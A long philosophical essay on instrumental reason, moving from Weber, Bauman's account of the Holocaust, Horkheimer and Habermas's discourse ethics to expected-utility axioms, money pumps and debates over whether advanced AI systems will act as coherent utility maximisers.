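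Weber didn't want politicians just to consider consequences forever, either. He most admired the person who feels the weight of the consequences and still reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." At that point, Weber thought, the two ethics complement each other. This view is attractive, but it leaves open where that point should come. One minister might reach it when asked to sign an order for torture, and another, just as sincerely, when asked to sign a peace treaty.

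### Warring gods

Weber thought that no science could fill this gap. In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture, he listed what a teacher can do for students who have to take a stand on a question of value. She can tell them which means they would need and what side effects to expect. If they can't accept the means, they will have to choose between the means and the end. She can also show them which ultimate outlooks their stand is consistent with and which it contradicts. In Weber's image, she can show them which god they are serving and which they are offending, but she can't tell them which god to serve.

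According to Weber, even in medicine the aim is taken for granted. Doctors know a great deal about how to keep people alive, but whether a particular life is worth prolonging is a question outside medical science. He also thought that no one could refute the Sermon on the Mount scientifically. If a man hits you, you can turn the other cheek, or resist him so that you don't share the blame for the evil he goes on to do. Weber saw dignity in both, and thought each person has to decide which is God for him and which is the devil.

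This gives reasoning more to do than Hume's description of it as the slave of the passions might suggest, and much of politics consists of arguments about means and side effects. But Weber, like Hume, leaves final aims beyond the judgment of reason. His argument for this is weaker than his confidence in it. He wondered how anyone could decide scientifically between the value of French and of German culture. Perhaps nobody could, but the difficulty of comparing two good things doesn't show that destroying both would be no worse an aim than promoting either.

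Weber also moves quickly from what science can't settle to what reason can't settle. By his own account, science can't prove that its results are worth knowing, or show that the rules of logic are valid without relying on them. Yet people who accept those rules aren't merely choosing an ultimate value. Parfit could say the same of people who believe that agony is bad. Jürgen Habermas objected that Weber had overlooked what people can settle by giving one another reasons.

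### Bauman on the Holocaust

In *Modernity and the Holocaust*, the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman (1989) used Weber's ideas about rational organisation to explain mass murder. He thought modern civilisation produced the Holocaust from ingredients that were each normal. He complained that sociologists treated it instead as a failure of modern civilisation to contain barbarism.

Bauman took much of his evidence from historians. He quotes Henry Feingold's description of Auschwitz as an extension of the factory system, in which managers marked deaths per day on production charts, the railways delivered people like other cargo, and an advanced chemical industry supplied the gas. Raul Hilberg, whose history of the Holocaust Bauman admired most, concluded that the machinery of destruction was organised German society in one of its special roles. Hilberg also found that the state railway charged the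 SS a fare for each deportee. Children under ten travelled at half price and large groups got a discount, and a clerk could work out the bill correctly without thinking about where the passengers were going.

Weber held that a civil servant who thinks an order wrong should object to it, but that if his superiors insist, his honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. Otherwise, he thought, the whole apparatus would fall apart. He expected political leaders to take personal responsibility for what the apparatus did. Under a dictatorship, nobody could hold those leaders responsible, and the officials went on obeying.

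In a passage that *Bauman on the Holocaust* (2021) reproduces, Bauman called modern civilisation a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust. He didn't claim that bureaucracy causes genocide by itself. He also argued that modern societies tend to free violence from moral judgement and treat it as a matter of calculation.

### Ideology and hatred

Parsons had drawn almost the opposite lesson from Weber while the Nazis were still in power. In his introduction to Weber's book, he described Nazism as a revolt against the rational institutions of the West and feared its victory would stifle science and revive superstition.

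Several of Bauman's critics also stress what was irrational about Nazism. In *Auschwitz i nowoczesność*, Krupa (2012) lists the historian Yehuda Bauer among those who give the key role to ideology. Daniel Goldhagen argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that ordinary Germans killed Jews because they hated them and thought it was right. The sociologist Natan Sznaider calls Goldhagen's account sensational and links it to an older tradition of blaming something peculiar to Germany.

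The sociologist Larry Ray notes that extensive research since Bauman's book could be seen to cast doubt on whether the Holocaust was essentially a calculated, bureaucratic process. German units and their local helpers shot well over a million Jews in Eastern Europe, often at the edge of a pit and close enough to see their faces. A clerk's distance from the gas chambers can't explain how those men were able to kill.

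The regime also went on killing when this harmed its war effort. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic region, asked the ministry in Berlin whether he should have all the Jews there killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers. The ministry replied that economic considerations should play no part. This fits Weber's description of value rationality better than that of purposive rationality, since the people who made the policy pursued their cause without weighing it against the needs of their own war.

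Bauman can accept most of this, because one necessary condition does not rule out others. He also considered aims. Palmer and Brzeziński, in *Editors' introduction*, say that he saw modernity as an obsessive pursuit of order, which could lead to the Gulag as well as to Auschwitz. His opponents can likewise accept that hatred could not empty a continent's ghettos within a few years without timetables.

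They still disagree about which matters more, and I think the critics have the better case. Almost every modern state has railways and civil servants, but very few have built death camps, so bureaucracy can't explain why Germany did. *Bauman on the Holocaust* points out that several of the conditions Bauman emphasised, such as the removal of all opposition, are features of totalitarian states in particular. Mass murder doesn't always need modern industry, either. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, largely with machetes and clubs, though local officials helped organise the killing. Bauman's account is more convincing about how so many people who weren't fanatics came to take part.

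### What protected people

The railway clerk's bill was as correct as the miller's accounts, but its accuracy protected nobody and only helped the trains to run.

Purposive rationality protected some people for a time. The Łódź ghetto lasted longer than any other large ghetto in occupied Poland, mainly because its workshops supplied the German army. Its inmates were safe only while someone in power valued their work more than their deaths. In August 1944, the SS sent most of those who remained to Auschwitz.

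A sense of responsibility didn't help either when the leaders wanted the result. In a secret speech at Posen in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told Nazi officials that he and his men had taken upon themselves the responsibility for killing the Jews. He added that they would take the secret to their graves, so he had no intention of answering to anyone for it.

People who hid Jews in occupied Poland risked execution, often for strangers. If they had weighed everything they wanted, including their own lives and their children's, many would have had to refuse. Some were value-rational in Weber's sense, and their refusal to weigh the consequences acted as an absolute limit, somewhat like the constraints that designers might put on an AI system's objective. But the committed Nazis in Berlin had also refused to weigh the consequences, so it mattered which value a person held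 absolutely.

It was also hard to know in advance who would hold the right one. Bauman describes how the sociologist Nechama Tec looked for a connection between people's readiness to rescue Jews and their class, education, religion or politics, and found none. She thought most of the rescuers would have led ordinary lives if the Holocaust hadn't happened, and their neighbours might never have noticed anything unusual about them.

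## Horkheimer and Habermas on instrumental reason

Weber left the choice of ultimate values to each person. Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher, thought this gave up on reason too soon. He directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, whose members became known as the Frankfurt School, and moved it to New York in 1934 after the Nazis came to power. He argued that philosophers had once expected reason to judge people's aims, but modern societies used reason only to pursue those aims.

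### Subjective and objective reason

Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, distinguished two ideas of reason. The first, subjective reason, is the ability to classify, infer and calculate, and so to find the right means to a given end. People who think of reason this way seldom ask whether the end itself is reasonable. If they do, they take "reasonable" to mean only that the end helps a person, or the community that person depends on, to survive.

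On this view, people can compare two aims only as means to a third. Suppose a town council has to choose between a theatre and a car park. If both are meant to bring in shoppers, the councillors can work out which would bring more. But if one councillor wants the theatre because plays are worth seeing, no calculation can show that she is right or wrong.

Objective reason is a rational order in the world itself, which includes the proper aims of human beings. Horkheimer found this idea in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They thought that a person's life was reasonable to the extent that it fitted this order. Choosing effective means to an aim was still part of reason, but only a small part.

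Subjective reason is roughly instrumental rationality, but objective reason goes further than substantive rationality because it implies that the universe has a rational order. Parfit thought that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, but he didn't need to believe in such an order to think so.

Horkheimer also described how subjective reason displaced objective reason. People first used their own thinking to attack superstition. To call a myth false, they needed ideas they took to be true, so they built new accounts of an objective order. Plato, for example, developed his theory of ideas out of the number mysticism of the Pythagoreans. Later thinkers attacked these accounts as myths too. Horkheimer wrote that the claim that freedom is better than oppression eventually came to sound as meaningless as the claim that red is more beautiful than blue. He thought Weber had contributed to this,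 because Weber recognized no kind of rationality by which people could tell a better end from a worse one.

Horkheimer considered the change politically dangerous. Many people had accepted human rights because the rights were a good instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace. If powerful businesses later find a dictatorship more useful, and reason is only subjective, the only argument anyone can give them against it is that it might harm their own interests. In his wartime essay *End of Reason*, Horkheimer remarked that modern warfare needs this kind of reason as much as business does.

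Horkheimer went further in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which he and the philosopher Theodor Adorno began writing in 1942. They described how cultural progress turns into its opposite. They argued that people sought knowledge to free themselves from their fear of nature, learned to control nature by treating it as raw material, and then came to treat each other the same way.

This history is too sweeping to test, and Horkheimer admitted that both ideas of reason had been present from the start. Belief in an objective order didn't reliably protect people. Aristotle believed in one and thought nature had made some people slaves. Even if citizens are safer when they all believe in objective reason, it doesn't follow that the belief is true.

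### The missing standard

A critic of modern reason needs a standard to judge it by, and Horkheimer didn't think anyone could simply return to Plato's. According to Habermas in *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, Horkheimer's circle had found a standard in the 1930s in the art and philosophy of the European middle class. They could point, for example, to a factory owner who praised liberty but gave his workers none. But this kind of criticism works only if liberty is worth having. Banoun and Hamouche (2026) point out in *From Instrumental Reason to Communicative Rationality* that a critic who equates all reason with domination can no longer explain what is wrong with domination.

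The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends Horkheimer and Adorno against the charge that they rejected reason. The two wrote that they wanted to prepare the way for a positive conception of enlightenment. Adorno complained that people had perfected the means of domination at the expense of the goal, a rational human order. This defense seems right about their intentions, but it leaves open how anyone could tell whether an order was rational.

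Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who had been Adorno's assistant in the 1950s, tried to answer that question. He grew up under the Nazis and learned the extent of their crimes from the Nuremberg trials. Just after Habermas died, the philosopher Joseph Heath wrote *The Two Nightmares of Jürgen Habermas* for Persuasion. In it, he asks the reader to imagine being twelve and singing with friends at a Hitler Youth camp. How could a boy there work out that he was on the wrong side, when everyone he trusted agreed with him?

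### Influencing people and reaching agreement

Habermas looked for his standard in the way people talk. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he linked the rationality of a statement or an act to whether people can criticize it and defend it with reasons. If a man says a bridge is safe, he claims that this is true. If he crosses it to save time, he claims in effect that crossing it is a good way to save time. He may be wrong about either, and other people can tell him why. These claims concern only facts and means, but Habermas thought people can criticize and defend moral claims in a similar way.

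He distinguished three kinds of action:

- In instrumental action, a person works on things to get a result, as when a woman bleeds a radiator.
- In strategic action, she influences other people to get a result, as when she invents a cheaper offer so that a plumber will lower his price.
- In communicative action, people coordinate their plans by reaching an agreement, and each is free to reject what the others claim.

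Habermas often wrote as if strategic action were selfish, but critics have pointed out that it needn't be. Someone might bluff at an auction to save money for a charity. Communicative action needn't be selfless, either, since people usually make requests because they want something.

Suppose a nurse called Elena says to her colleague Tom, "Could you take my shift on Saturday? My sister is getting married." On Habermas's account, she makes three claims at once, which he called validity claims:

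- Truth: she has a shift on Saturday, the wedding is that day, and Tom is able to work then.
- Rightness: it is proper for her to ask Tom for this, given the rules of the ward and what the nurses owe each other.
- Sincerity: she means what she says, and isn't just after a day at the beach.

Tom can challenge any of these claims. He might say that he is already working on Saturday, that he has covered her last three weekends, or that she told him last week she would never go to that wedding. Elena could then show him the rota, remind him that she worked his Christmas shift, or explain that she and her sister have made up. If Tom accepts her reasons, he has made a commitment as well as agreed to some facts, and she can count on him to turn up. In his earlier book *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, Habermas listed a fourth claim, that the speaker's words are comprehensible.

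Elena could also get her way by lying about the wedding. Her lie would work only if Tom took it for an honest request, so Habermas argued that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones. If he was right, reason can't consist only of finding means to ends, because people couldn't even deceive each other without another kind of reason.

Elena could instead threaten to report an old mistake of Tom's, and a threat works without any pretence of honesty. *Reason and Communication* (Fuchs, 2026) gives the example of an anonymous death threat on the internet. Habermas would call this strategic action that merely uses language. Fuchs would still call it communication, since the victim understands the message and responds to it.

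Tom can also understand Elena's request but still think she has no right to make it. This is a difficulty for Habermas, who held that understanding what people say involves knowing what reasons would make it acceptable. Heath (1998), in *What is a Validity Claim?*, notes that Habermas never precisely defined a validity claim, and said only that rightness and sincerity are analogous to truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, most commentators think he failed to prove that communicative action is the basic kind of action, though some still find the distinction useful. It is useful to Tom, who needs to know whether Elena is making a request or a threat.

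### A second measure of rationalization

Habermas used this distinction to criticize Weber's account of how Western societies became more rational. Weber built his types of action around purposive rationality and treated the other types as departures from it. Habermas objected that Weber therefore measured progress in rationality only by the growth of calculation and efficient organization. By that measure, a modern society's main achievements are its firms and offices, and it is easy to conclude that reason leads to what Weber called an iron cage. Scambler's *A Brief Intro to Habermas' Critical Theory* summarizes Habermas's complaint that Weber, and then Horkheimer and Adorno, wrongly thought this outcome was inevitable.

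Habermas proposed also measuring how far people have to justify their arrangements with reasons that others may reject. A husband in 1800 could tell his wife to obey him because wives always had. His descendant would have to give his own wife some other reason, and she could reject it. Weber's theory had no place for this kind of progress because he thought argument couldn't settle ultimate values.

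Societies have therefore become more rational in two ways, and Habermas thought that one was crowding out the other. What he called the "lifeworld" is the shared background knowledge that people rely on when they talk, along with the parts of life they coordinate mainly by talking, such as families and civic groups. The "system" is mainly the economy and the state administration, where money and power coordinate what people do. For example, bakers use less wheat when its price rises, without having to agree to do so.

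Habermas accepted the need for the system, because nobody could run a modern economy by discussion. But he objected to what he called the colonization of the lifeworld, in which money or power replaces talk in tasks that only talk can do. On this account, instrumental reason does harm when it spreads beyond the tasks it suits. If Elena's hospital starts paying nurses extra for unpopular shifts, this may do no harm. If parents pay their son to visit his grandmother, he may never learn why he should visit her. Habermas thought researchers would have to find out case by case where replacing talk causes damage.

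The line between system and lifeworld is less clear than Habermas suggested. In *The Critique of Power*, Honneth objects that Habermas's model divides society into a system without norms and a lifeworld without power. But a husband may control his wife by controlling the bank account, and nurses argue about fairness at work every day. Habermas can still say that talk matters more in some places than in others, but he can't assume that families are free of domination or that offices are free of morality.

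### Testing an aim by discussion

When Tom tells Elena that she has asked too often, they have to stop arranging Saturday and argue about what is fair. Habermas called this kind of argument "discourse", and his theory of it is called discourse ethics. He borrowed rules for it from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, anyone who can speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use force or pressure to stop them.

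Habermas based two principles on this idea. They concern norms, which are rules about how people may or must act. In plain words:

- The discourse principle: a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion.
- The universalization principle: a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable effects on each person's interests if people generally followed it.

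Kant's test also concerned rules for everyone, but a person could carry it out alone. Habermas (1998) objected that Kant assumed each person could imagine being in everyone else's situation. People who live very different lives often can't do this well, so they have to ask each other.

To test an aim by these principles, people first have to turn it into a norm. Suppose a city of 500,000 wants to build a dam for electricity, and the dam would flood a village of 300. The test could go like this:

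1. State the norm: "A city may flood a village if it needs electricity."
2. Identify everyone affected, including the villagers, the city's residents and the fishermen downstream.
3. Let them all explain what the dam would do to their interests. The fishermen may know, as the engineers don't, that it would block the salmon.
4. Compare the alternatives, such as a wind farm that would cost more.
5. Ask whether everyone could freely accept the norm, given all this.

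The villagers could hardly accept the norm as it stands, because it would let the city leave them homeless. They might accept a narrower norm that allows flooding only if there is no reasonable alternative and the city builds them new homes nearby. The city can't simply outvote them, since the test requires everyone's agreement. But one villager can't block the dam just by demanding a fortune. He has to give a reason the others could accept, and he probably wouldn't accept such a demand from someone holding up his own electricity.

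The nuclear madman's aim fails because the people he wants to kill couldn't accept a norm that allowed it. But Talia's plan to count the blades of grass in her garden affects hardly anyone else, so it passes. Habermas left the question of what makes a life good to what he called ethical discourse, in which people consider who they are and what they value. The principles can therefore show that an aim is wrong, but not that it is sound.

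Several critics, including Seyla Benhabib and Hilary Putnam, argue that Habermas cannot separate these questions. Suppose an old villager refuses to move because her parents' graves are in the valley. The others cannot decide how much her reason should count without discussing what is worth caring about.

### Mistaken and forced agreement

The villagers might agree to the dam because the power company employs most of them, or because they have always believed that city people matter more. Habermas can reply that this agreement doesn't count, because his rules forbid pressure, including pressure that people have internalized. Anyone who notices such pressure later can reopen the discussion.

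People can also agree freely and still be wrong, since everyone may trust a faulty survey and accept a dam that will burst. Habermas came to accept that a statement of fact can be false even if people would agree on it under ideal conditions, but he still held that the rightness of a norm consists in its deserving everyone's agreement. Parfit's defenders can ask why a norm deserves agreement. If everyone would reject a norm that permits torture because torture is agonizing, then the agony seems to make the norm wrong, and the agreement to reject it is only a sign of this.

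Christopher McMahon raises a related problem. Habermas seems to want the villagers to judge together whether the norm is valid, rather than decide separately and then compare answers. But if the norm is valid only once everyone agrees, none of them has a basis for deciding whether to agree. And if one villager later changes his mind, the norm stops being valid, so the others can't tell him that he is mistaken. Habermas could avoid this by saying that a norm is valid if everyone *would* agree to it for good reasons, but then its validity would depend mostly on those reasons rather than on the agreement.

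### Conditions that nobody meets

No real discussion follows all of Habermas's rules. Meetings have to end, some people speak better than others, and the company can afford more engineers than the village can. Habermas thought that people still take these rules for granted whenever they argue seriously. If the mayor locked opponents out of the hall, he undermines his own claim that the village was persuaded. The rules also give people a way to criticize real discussions, including those that AI systems now help run.

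This is a good answer to the charge that the ideal is useless, but it doesn't settle what the city should do. The mayor must still guess what everyone would agree to if they had unlimited time and equal skill. Habermas also let participants speak for people who are absent, since nobody could gather everyone a norm affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Habermas points out that a real discussion then becomes very similar to one person imagining everybody's point of view, which is what he criticized in Kant. Even so, a real meeting has one advantage over the mayor's imagination, which is that the fishermen can tell him if he misunderstands them.

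### Those who can't speak

Babies, animals and people not yet born can't correct him. Alexy's list allows only those who can speak and act to take part in the discussion, although a norm may affect many others. The usual reply is that someone can speak for them. A biologist might speak for the salmon, and a parent for the children who will live below the dam.

An advocate can make sure that nobody forgets these interests, but this changes what the agreement means. A villager who accepts the dam accepts what it will do to her own life, while a biologist who accepts it for the salmon is only judging that it treats them acceptably. To make that judgment, he needs some standard other than their agreement.

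Benhabib argued that Habermas also leaves out much of what people owe to those they look after. She objected to limiting morality to questions of justice, because this treats care for particular people as a private matter. A father who gets up at night for his baby isn't following a norm that the two of them could discuss. Habermas can say that everyone would agree to a norm requiring parents to look after their babies, but this seems a roundabout way to explain why the father should get up.

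### Respect as a premise

Habermas first hoped to derive the universalization principle from the rules of discourse and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. To identify the rules, he looked for statements that conflict with the act of making them. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is an example, because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents himself as believing it. The mayor's boast that he convinced the village by locking out his opponents is meant to show a similar conflict.

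But rules for arguing with people don't cover how to treat them afterwards. A judge might let a prisoner say everything he wants to, answer each point honestly, and then have him shot for his religion. She would have respected him only as a partner in argument. Gewirth's argument leaves a similar gap, since his burglar can admit the owner's claim and still take the silver.

Almost nobody now thinks Habermas's derivation works. He gradually added stronger premises, and later presented the principle as a hypothesis that best explains how people justify norms. Benhabib proposed stating the missing premises openly, as universal respect and equal reciprocity. This is more honest, but someone who rejects equal respect can reject the conclusion too.

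The madman can also refuse to discuss his plans. Habermas thought people in modern societies can't avoid communicative action altogether, and even the madman probably learned what a button is by talking to someone. But he can discuss the wiring with an electrician without ever giving his victims a reason for his plans.

### Whether Habermas weakened the older critique

Roger Foster, in *Rethinking the Critique of Instrumental Reason* (2006), argues that Habermas made the concept of instrumental reason much less useful for criticizing society. Weber and Habermas both worried that modern people lose freedom and meaning. Foster reinterprets the loss of freedom as a process in which power integrates people into society, and the loss of meaning as a breakdown of moral life. He traces both to a distorted relation between language and experience, which Horkheimer and Adorno had noticed but Habermas's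 approach can't reveal.

To illustrate the worry, suppose a hospital's nurses record every patient's suffering on a form as a number from 0 to 10. After some years, they may discuss the numbers freely, follow all of Habermas's rules and agree on what to do, yet not notice that a man with a 3 is terrified of dying, because the terms they use leave out his fear.

Habermas could reply that any nurse is free to say the numbers are inadequate. That helps only if somebody notices the inadequacy, and Foster is right that fair rules of discussion don't ensure that anybody will. Yet a nurse who does notice still has to convince her colleagues, and she will do so by giving reasons. Foster's criticism therefore supports paying more attention to experience but doesn't remove the need for the kind of discussion Habermas described.

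### Assessments after his death

Heath defends much of Habermas's theory but claims less for it than Habermas first hoped to prove. He writes in Persuasion that it offers no knock-down argument that would convince a Nazi. He thinks it does show that equal standing and human rights aren't arbitrary values, because they develop a logic already present in communication. Anyone who makes a claim commits to justifying it, and in argument it doesn't matter who offers a reason. Heath concludes that societies that rely on talk will tend to become more equal over time.

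That is partly a prediction about history, and the evidence for it is mixed. Many countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote after long public arguments. But Germany in 1933 had a highly educated public and a free press, and the Nazis destroyed its democracy within months. Amy Allen objects that Habermas treats European modernity as the most advanced stage of a learning process, which makes it too easy to read history as progress towards his own values. Even a reliable trend towards equality wouldn't prove that equality is right.

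Fuchs thinks Habermas's view of communication is too positive, but indispensable for studying how money and power distort public debate. The theory is more convincing for this purpose than as a proof of morality. The boy at the Hitler Youth camp could use it without knowing any philosophy. He might notice that the people his leaders blame are never there to answer, and that neighbours who ask questions disappear. This would give him good reason to distrust the agreement around him, though he would still have to find out what was true.

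## What the axioms of rational choice permit

Habermas's test requires people to defend their aims to one another. Decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences fit together. Their usual standard is four axioms named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved a theorem about utility in the 1940s.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of a sunny picnic and a 30% chance of a wet one. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity, which apply to lotteries as they do to outcomes: the agent can compare any two, and its preferences never go in a circle. The other two are:

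- Continuity: if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

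Suppose a benefactor is considering three outcomes: a cure for malaria, no change, and a new plague. We can assign the cure a utility of 1 and the plague 0. If she is indifferent between no change and a lottery with a 90% chance of the cure and a 10% chance of the plague, then no change has a utility of 0.9. Doubling all her utilities, or adding 5 to each, would represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

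### Reversing every preference

Multiplying the utilities by minus one produces a destroyer, who ranks everything in the opposite order. The fourth option is a lottery with an even chance of the cure or the plague.

| | Benefactor | Destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | 1 | −1 |
| No change | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Even chance of cure or plague | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5 |
| Plague | 0 | 0 |

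The benefactor prefers the cure to no change, no change to the lottery, and the lottery to the plague. The destroyer ranks these options in the opposite order. He also reverses the benefactor's ranking of any other lotteries, because reversing the sign of every utility reverses the sign of every expected utility. The destroyer therefore has a utility function too, and by the theorem he satisfies all four axioms.

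Independence, for example, is easy to check directly. The destroyer's preferences are the reverse of the benefactor's, so if he prefers B to A, she prefers A to B. Her preferences satisfy independence, so she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the rest of the lottery is the same. He therefore prefers the 30% chance of B, as independence requires.

An agent can satisfy the axioms of rational choice whether it aims to help people or to destroy them. As Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais accepted this consequence, remarking that, apart from the need for consistency, "Ends are completely arbitrary" (quoted in Kim, *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*).

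A theorist could exclude the destroyer by adding a fifth axiom that requires agents to prefer cures to plagues. But this axiom would be a claim about what is worth wanting, and the theorist would have to defend it on grounds other than consistency.

The same limit applies to tests of AI systems. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checking language models against such axioms and penalizing violations during training. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. If it bets accordingly, it will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It will then have paid £1.10 for two tickets that are certain to return exactly £1 between them. An examiner can find this mistake without knowing anything about the weather, which makes the test easy to run. For the same reason, the test can't catch a model whose beliefs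 about the weather are coherent but wrong, or one that consistently favours plagues. Andrews warns that the beliefs and utility function of a model that satisfies every axiom "could be terrible".

### Money pumps

It isn't obvious why an agent should satisfy the axioms at all. The usual defence of transitivity is an argument called the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash, and a trader makes it three offers:

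1. The trader offers C for A. The agent pays 1 and now has C and 99.
2. The trader offers B for C. The agent pays 1 and now has B and 98.
3. The trader offers A for B. The agent pays 1 and now has A and 97.

The agent is back where it began and 3 poorer. It would have done better to refuse every offer.

Something is clearly wrong with these preferences if the agent cares about money, but the pump, like a wide-scope requirement, doesn't show which of the three to give up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, uses pizza toppings to make the point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone with circular preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom can rank the toppings in at least six consistent orders, and any of these stops the loss. If A, B and C are the cure, no change and the plague, the agent can escape the pump by ranking the cure first or by ranking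 the plague first.

An agent can be money-pumped even if it sees all three offers coming. *Rational choice*, a philosophy paper, discusses a pump designed for such an agent, known as the Rabinowicz money pump. Alice starts with A and knows that she can make one swap each morning from Monday to Wednesday, for 1 cent a time. If she never swaps, she keeps A. One swap gets her C for 1 cent in total, two get her B for 2 cents, and three get her A again for 3 cents. She prefers each of these results to the one with one fewer swap, so she knows that on Wednesday she will swap whatever she has. This means that swapping on Tuesday will add one to her total, so she swaps then too, and the same reasoning applies on Monday. She ends up with A and is 3 cents poorer.

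But Alice loses only because she compares outcomes two at a time. *Rational choice* suggests that on Monday she could look at all four together and decide that she'd be happy with any of them except A minus 3 cents. She could then refuse the first offer, which leaves at most two swaps, too few to reach A minus 3 cents. Her preferences are still circular, but she avoids the money pump. The money pump is therefore good evidence against combining circular preferences with comparing outcomes two at a time, but weaker evidence against circular preferences alone.

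### Coherence arguments about AI

Yudkowsky and others used this defence of the axioms to predict how advanced AI would behave. They argued that if an agent that breaks the axioms wastes things it wants, a sufficiently advanced AI system won't break them, and people can predict its behaviour as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Yudkowsky illustrates the connection with Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save one child, or $10,000 on training nurses in hygiene, which will save 100 people in expectation. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the training, he could have saved more people for less money. Leaving aside options too big for his budget, Robert avoids wasting lives only if his choices fit some consistent price per life, whether or not he ever thinks about such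 a price.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that this would make Robert good. Robert could value one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds and still be coherent. The theorem, Yudkowsky wrote, "says nothing about which things to value more than others". If his argument works, it gives people a reason to expect advanced AI systems to be effective, whatever goals those systems have.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems of the kind this argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with a utility function, but it doesn't show that agents who violate the axioms will waste money or lives. Showing that requires a money pump for each axiom, and money pumps rely on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley thought completeness was the weak point, especially since the most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms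 assume it.

Suppose Ines has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for the Lisbon job would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has a preferential gap between the jobs, and her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign the original offers equal utility, and the extra £100 would then make her prefer Lisbon.

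A trader might try to exploit this. Ines holds the Lisbon job at £50,000, and the trader offers to swap it for the Oslo job, which she doesn't consider worse. He then offers her the Lisbon job back at £49,900, which she doesn't consider worse than Oslo either. If she accepts both offers, she loses £100 a year for nothing. But her preferences don't require her to accept them. Thornley pointed out that she can follow a policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second offer, and the trader couldn't exploit her even though her preferences would still be incomplete.

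In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for a more modest purpose. Thornley asked whether AI systems will actually decide by maximizing expected utility, while Bales asks only whether they will behave as if they did. Bales doesn't develop this reply, but Ines's case suggests how it might go. Someone watching her take Oslo and then refuse the worse Lisbon job could predict her choices by supposing that she liked Oslo better all along. But if she hadn't already turned down the better Lisbon job, she might have chosen the worse one over Oslo. Her choices depend on her history, so no single ranking of the jobs predicts them all.

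Bales also rejects the wider prediction. He notes that nobody has found a money pump that works on agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might refuse to accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 1% risk or a 0.001% risk. This may seem foolish, but each penny removes a risk the agent wants to avoid, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

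Nor is it clear that capable agents avoid being pumped. Consider a company with three directors and three plans, X, Y and Z:

- Alice ranks them Z, X, Y.
- Bob ranks them X, Y, Z.
- Carol ranks them Y, Z, X.

A board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards often decide this way even though companies compete fiercely, presumably because few rivals can exploit such a cycle. People who want to take advantage of others usually lie to them or threaten them, and coherent preferences don't protect against that. Making an AI system perfectly coherent also takes computing power and training that developers could use for something else, such as improving its understanding of the stock market.

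Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid losses will probably make AI systems somewhat more coherent, mainly in situations where incoherence would cause significant losses. This seems the most defensible version of Yudkowsky's prediction, and it leaves open what aims the systems will have.

### How finely to describe an outcome

Circular preferences violate transitivity, but whether preferences are circular depends on how one describes the outcomes. In an example of Bales's, a man swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. He looks like the victim of a money pump, but he may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. In that case, an apple at two is a different outcome from an apple at noon, and his preferences aren't circular.

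Any behaviour can be described as maximizing utility, by assigning a utility of 1 to everything the agent actually does and 0 to everything else it could have done. If outcomes can be described in any way, the axioms rule out no behaviour.

John Broome used this point against followers of Hume in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). On his definitions, an extreme Humean thinks that no preference or pattern of preferences can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about individual preferences but thinks that some patterns, such as circular ones, are irrational. Most decision theorists who follow Hume are moderates.

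Broome's best-known example is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. His preferences seem circular until he distinguishes two ways of staying at home. He can then rank his options consistently:

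home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

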